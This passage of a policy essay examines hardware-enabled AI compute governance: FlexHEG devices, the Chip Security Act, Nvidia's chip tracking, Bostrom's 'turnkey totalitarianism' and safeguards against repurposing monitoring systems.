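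7. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret key. It can also disable the AI chip for good by blowing microscopic fuses.

The designers are confident that some version of this is feasible, but say it could take several years and that early versions may be less secure. No version could detect intent, such as whether a user who searches a computer system for flaws means to repair or exploit them.

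FlexHEG agreements could verify compliance with rules or enforce them. If an agreement only verifies, owners can run any workload, and the devices let them prove what they ran. Other countries decide how to respond to a violation or a refusal to answer. If the agreement enforces rules, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work, such as a training run above the cap. The processor accepts new rules only when all the approving states, or a large majority, have signed them. It can also shut the chip down if the owner has not installed an update for, say, three months.

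In a stricter variant, the chip runs only with a current licence. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, because an owner could block a stop signal.

They also warn that a global regime for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse". Their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), adds that some configurations would let the governments in charge pursue their own interests at everyone else's expense. The reports argue that devices that only verify would give states no new coercive power, since the owner knows what each statement reveals and can refuse to make it.

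That reassurance is only partly convincing. A government can punish owners who refuse, and an owner could no longer truthfully say that nobody has the records. A verifying device also contains nearly everything an enforcing one needs. The remaining difference is in the *firmware*, the basic software that runs the device, so in the earlier model *s*, the share of the cost already covered, is close to 1. The designers recognise this and suggest that a verifying device should have no mechanism for forced updates.

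Enforcement has an advantage for a treaty, because a state cannot simply decide one morning to ignore the cap. But a state that secretly defeats the rules on its own chips gets a longer head start while everyone else's chips still obey. Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds with a simple model. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, cheating first is worth

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w*

where *U* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the cheat's chance of winning if it does not. They suggest that an agreement could be stable with *U* at 1.5, *d* at 10 per cent and *w* at 75 per cent. In fact those figures give 1.01, so cheating would pay very slightly. If quick detection cut *w* to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81. They expect a head start to be smaller under verification, because the others can respond as soon as they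 discover the breach, and so they think that kind of agreement would probably be more stable.

### Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a broader version of the danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His worry about what he called "turnkey totalitarianism" can be set out in four premises:

1. Some future technology may let a few people kill millions, for instance with a home-made virus, and police who act only after the crime would be too late.
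2. Preventing this could require the ability to watch nearly everyone and intervene quickly.
3. Such a system takes time to build, so a prudent government might build it before the danger is certain and leave it switched off.
4. Whoever later controls the system can switch it on for another purpose.

Building the system is therefore risky even if the builders never intend to oppress anyone. Bostrom thought people had to weigh this risk against the catastrophe the system might prevent, and he suggested technical and institutional safeguards.

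The first premise is speculative, but supporters of strict limits on AI accept something like it. The third describes FlexHEG well, since its designers want research to begin before anyone knows whether the devices will be necessary. The fourth repeats Church's 1975 warning. The second premise is the most doubtful for AI, because training a large model currently takes a building full of chips, which inspectors can monitor without monitoring anyone's home.

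### The American dispute over chip location

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy them in other countries and ship them there. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The sponsors aim to make American chips harder to steal and to deny computing power to adversaries, according to a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location verification would let the United States export more chips, because it would not need broad restrictions to prevent smuggling. It also says that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies would not enable government surveillance.

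Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, responded in early August 2025 to proposals for remote controls in AI hardware. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as tools for diagnosing faults. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993, as a historical example.

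The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but let police decrypt them. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key and would hand over the halves when police had legal authority for a wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that police used to identify which key to request. The chip checked this data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep guessing until a forgery passed, and the user could then make encrypted calls that police could not decrypt. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government eventually gave up the scheme.

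The Clipper chip supports Nvidia's claim that customers distrust products with a government back door. But Blaze's attack on Clipper let users escape the government's control, whereas Nvidia warned that outsiders would take control of the chips. The Greek wiretaps would have been a better example of that risk. Location checks also differ from kill switches. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that under the Chip Security Act, officials could find a diverted chip but not disable it.

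Foreign buyers may not find that distinction reassuring. Shortly before Nvidia published its statement, China's internet regulator questioned the company about the H20, a less powerful chip made for Chinese customers to comply with the export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door and that Nvidia denied there was one. According to Windows Central, the concern reportedly arose at least partly from American talk of adding trackers to exported chips. Chinese customers could hardly verify Nvidia's denial without access to the chip's design.

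The House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

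In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, increased support for the bill. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling to China, but Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill and two related ones to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Commerce Department could accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final rules might not require anything inside the chip.

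In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that let customers monitor their chips' performance and could also show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will use it to verify their identity and location in American government audits.

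Within a year, a tool for customers had become a way of checking on them. The limit had been Nvidia's own principle that such software should be optional, which the company could drop by changing its terms. The new use required little technical work, because the software could already report the country. There are good reasons for the change, since smugglers would never volunteer to install a tracker. Nobody has shown that officials use the reports for anything except export controls. But Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would add the off switch the Chip Security Act lacks, by requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate.

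### What inspectors can do without

Defenders of monitoring reply that monitoring a few large data centres reveals very little about individuals. The cost of a training run roughly indicates who a limit would cover. An H100 chip at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 694,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A reporting rule with this threshold would therefore affect companies and governments but hardly any private citizens. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost $14,000, which a university department can afford, and one of 10²⁰ FLOP would cost $140, so a threshold that low would also cover hobbyists.

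The defence is therefore sound for high thresholds, but governments may have to lower them as algorithms improve. Each reduction would make Bostrom's second premise more plausible.

Arms inspections can also be designed to reveal less about the places inspected. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked similar inside its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so American inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister, without having to open it or see the warheads.

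Because some measurements would reveal too much about a warhead's design, engineers from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency later developed instruments with an *information barrier*. The detector measured the object in detail, but a computer showed the inspector only whether it met an agreed criterion, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. Inspectors never used these prototypes in a working agreement, partly for political reasons. Both sides also had to trust the computer, which might have secretly recorded the measurements or shown the wrong result. FlexHEG applies the same idea to AI chips and faces the same problem.

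### Which routes the safeguards block

Bostrom suggested that a monitoring system might need the permission of several independent parties and show each of them only what it needs. Each possible safeguard blocks some routes to redirection and leaves others open:

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow function | New rulers or intruders ordering the device to do something else | Combining its reports with other records |
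| Approval by several states | One government changing the rules alone | Governments agreeing on an abusive rule |
| Open design | A back door hidden in the plans | Tampering in the factory, or redirection in public |
| Deletion duties | Searches of old records | New collection, or secret copies |
| Planned removal | Monitoring that continues out of habit | Renewal during a crisis |

A monitoring device is hardest to redirect when its circuitry limits what it can do. A device that can only answer a landmark's signal cannot report what a company is training, even if a later government wants it to. If only the firmware limits the device, an update can expand what it does. FlexHEG is at the opposite extreme, because its designers chose a general-purpose processor so that it could enforce rules nobody has thought of yet.

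Requiring several states to approve new rules would stop a single government from switching off another country's chips. The Clipper chip had a weak form of this safeguard because its keys were split between two agencies, but both belonged to the same government. Aarne and Petrie would instead make rival powers sign every new rule. This would slow urgent changes, and if the powers cannot agree before the current rules expire, everyone's chips may shut down. To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the states extend the old rules. Consensus would also do little to protect citizens from their own governments. Three governments that distrust each other might still all want a rule that blocks AI models useful to dissidents.

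An open design lets outside experts look for back doors before anybody installs the device. This matters because people have suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards. But a chip can differ from its published plans, so Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to take apart a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. The sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if there were one, and one may be enough to extract a powerful model.

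Requirements to delete records seem to conflict with verification, since a country that wants to prove it never broke the cap needs a record of everything its chips did. The receipts ease this conflict because, once the guarantee processors have combined a month's receipts into a single signed statement, the owner can delete the details and keep the statement. A later government would then find out how much computing a company had done but not what the work was. However, inspectors who later doubted the devices could no longer check the deleted details.

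Whether monitoring can be removed on schedule depends on what happens to the chips at the deadline. Under FlexHEG's basic enforcement scheme, a chip stops or falls back to stricter rules if nobody renews the current ones. Owners would therefore press for renewal even if the original danger had passed. If the monitoring switched off and the chips kept running, its supporters would need votes to keep it, as with Section 702, but a country that wanted to escape the treaty could block renewal.

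### Rules that can be updated and rules that cannot be widened

A monitoring system needs updates to remain useful. Programmers must fix its faults, and governments must be able to lower the cap on computing power as algorithms improve. But an update can just as easily forbid another use or make the chip send reports to the police.

David Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEG, hoped to solve this by including rules that restrict future rules. An update could then lower the cap but could not, for example, make devices report their owners' activities to a government. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible for early versions. Engineers would have to define prohibited changes in a formal language precise enough for a machine to recognise them. The part of the firmware that enforced the definition could never change, so it would have to be right from the start.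 The governments that set the rules might also refuse to limit their own power to change them.

A cruder solution is a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. Owners could choose which updates to install, and would presumably accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect them from a later government that wants wider powers, but it would also let them ignore security fixes. The first rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could tighten them after an accident or an improvement in algorithms.

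Petrie and colleagues also consider a permanent guarantee for small clusters and approved models, which they compare to a bill of rights. The guarantee would keep governments from using the system against ordinary users. But if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw its approval.

Governments might do better to let updates change the threshold but not the kind of information a chip can reveal. The circuit could permit only one statement, that a training run stayed below the threshold, and updates could move the threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the threshold were lowered to match, it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. To monitor smaller runs or learn anything else about them, governments would then have to persuade owners to install new chips.
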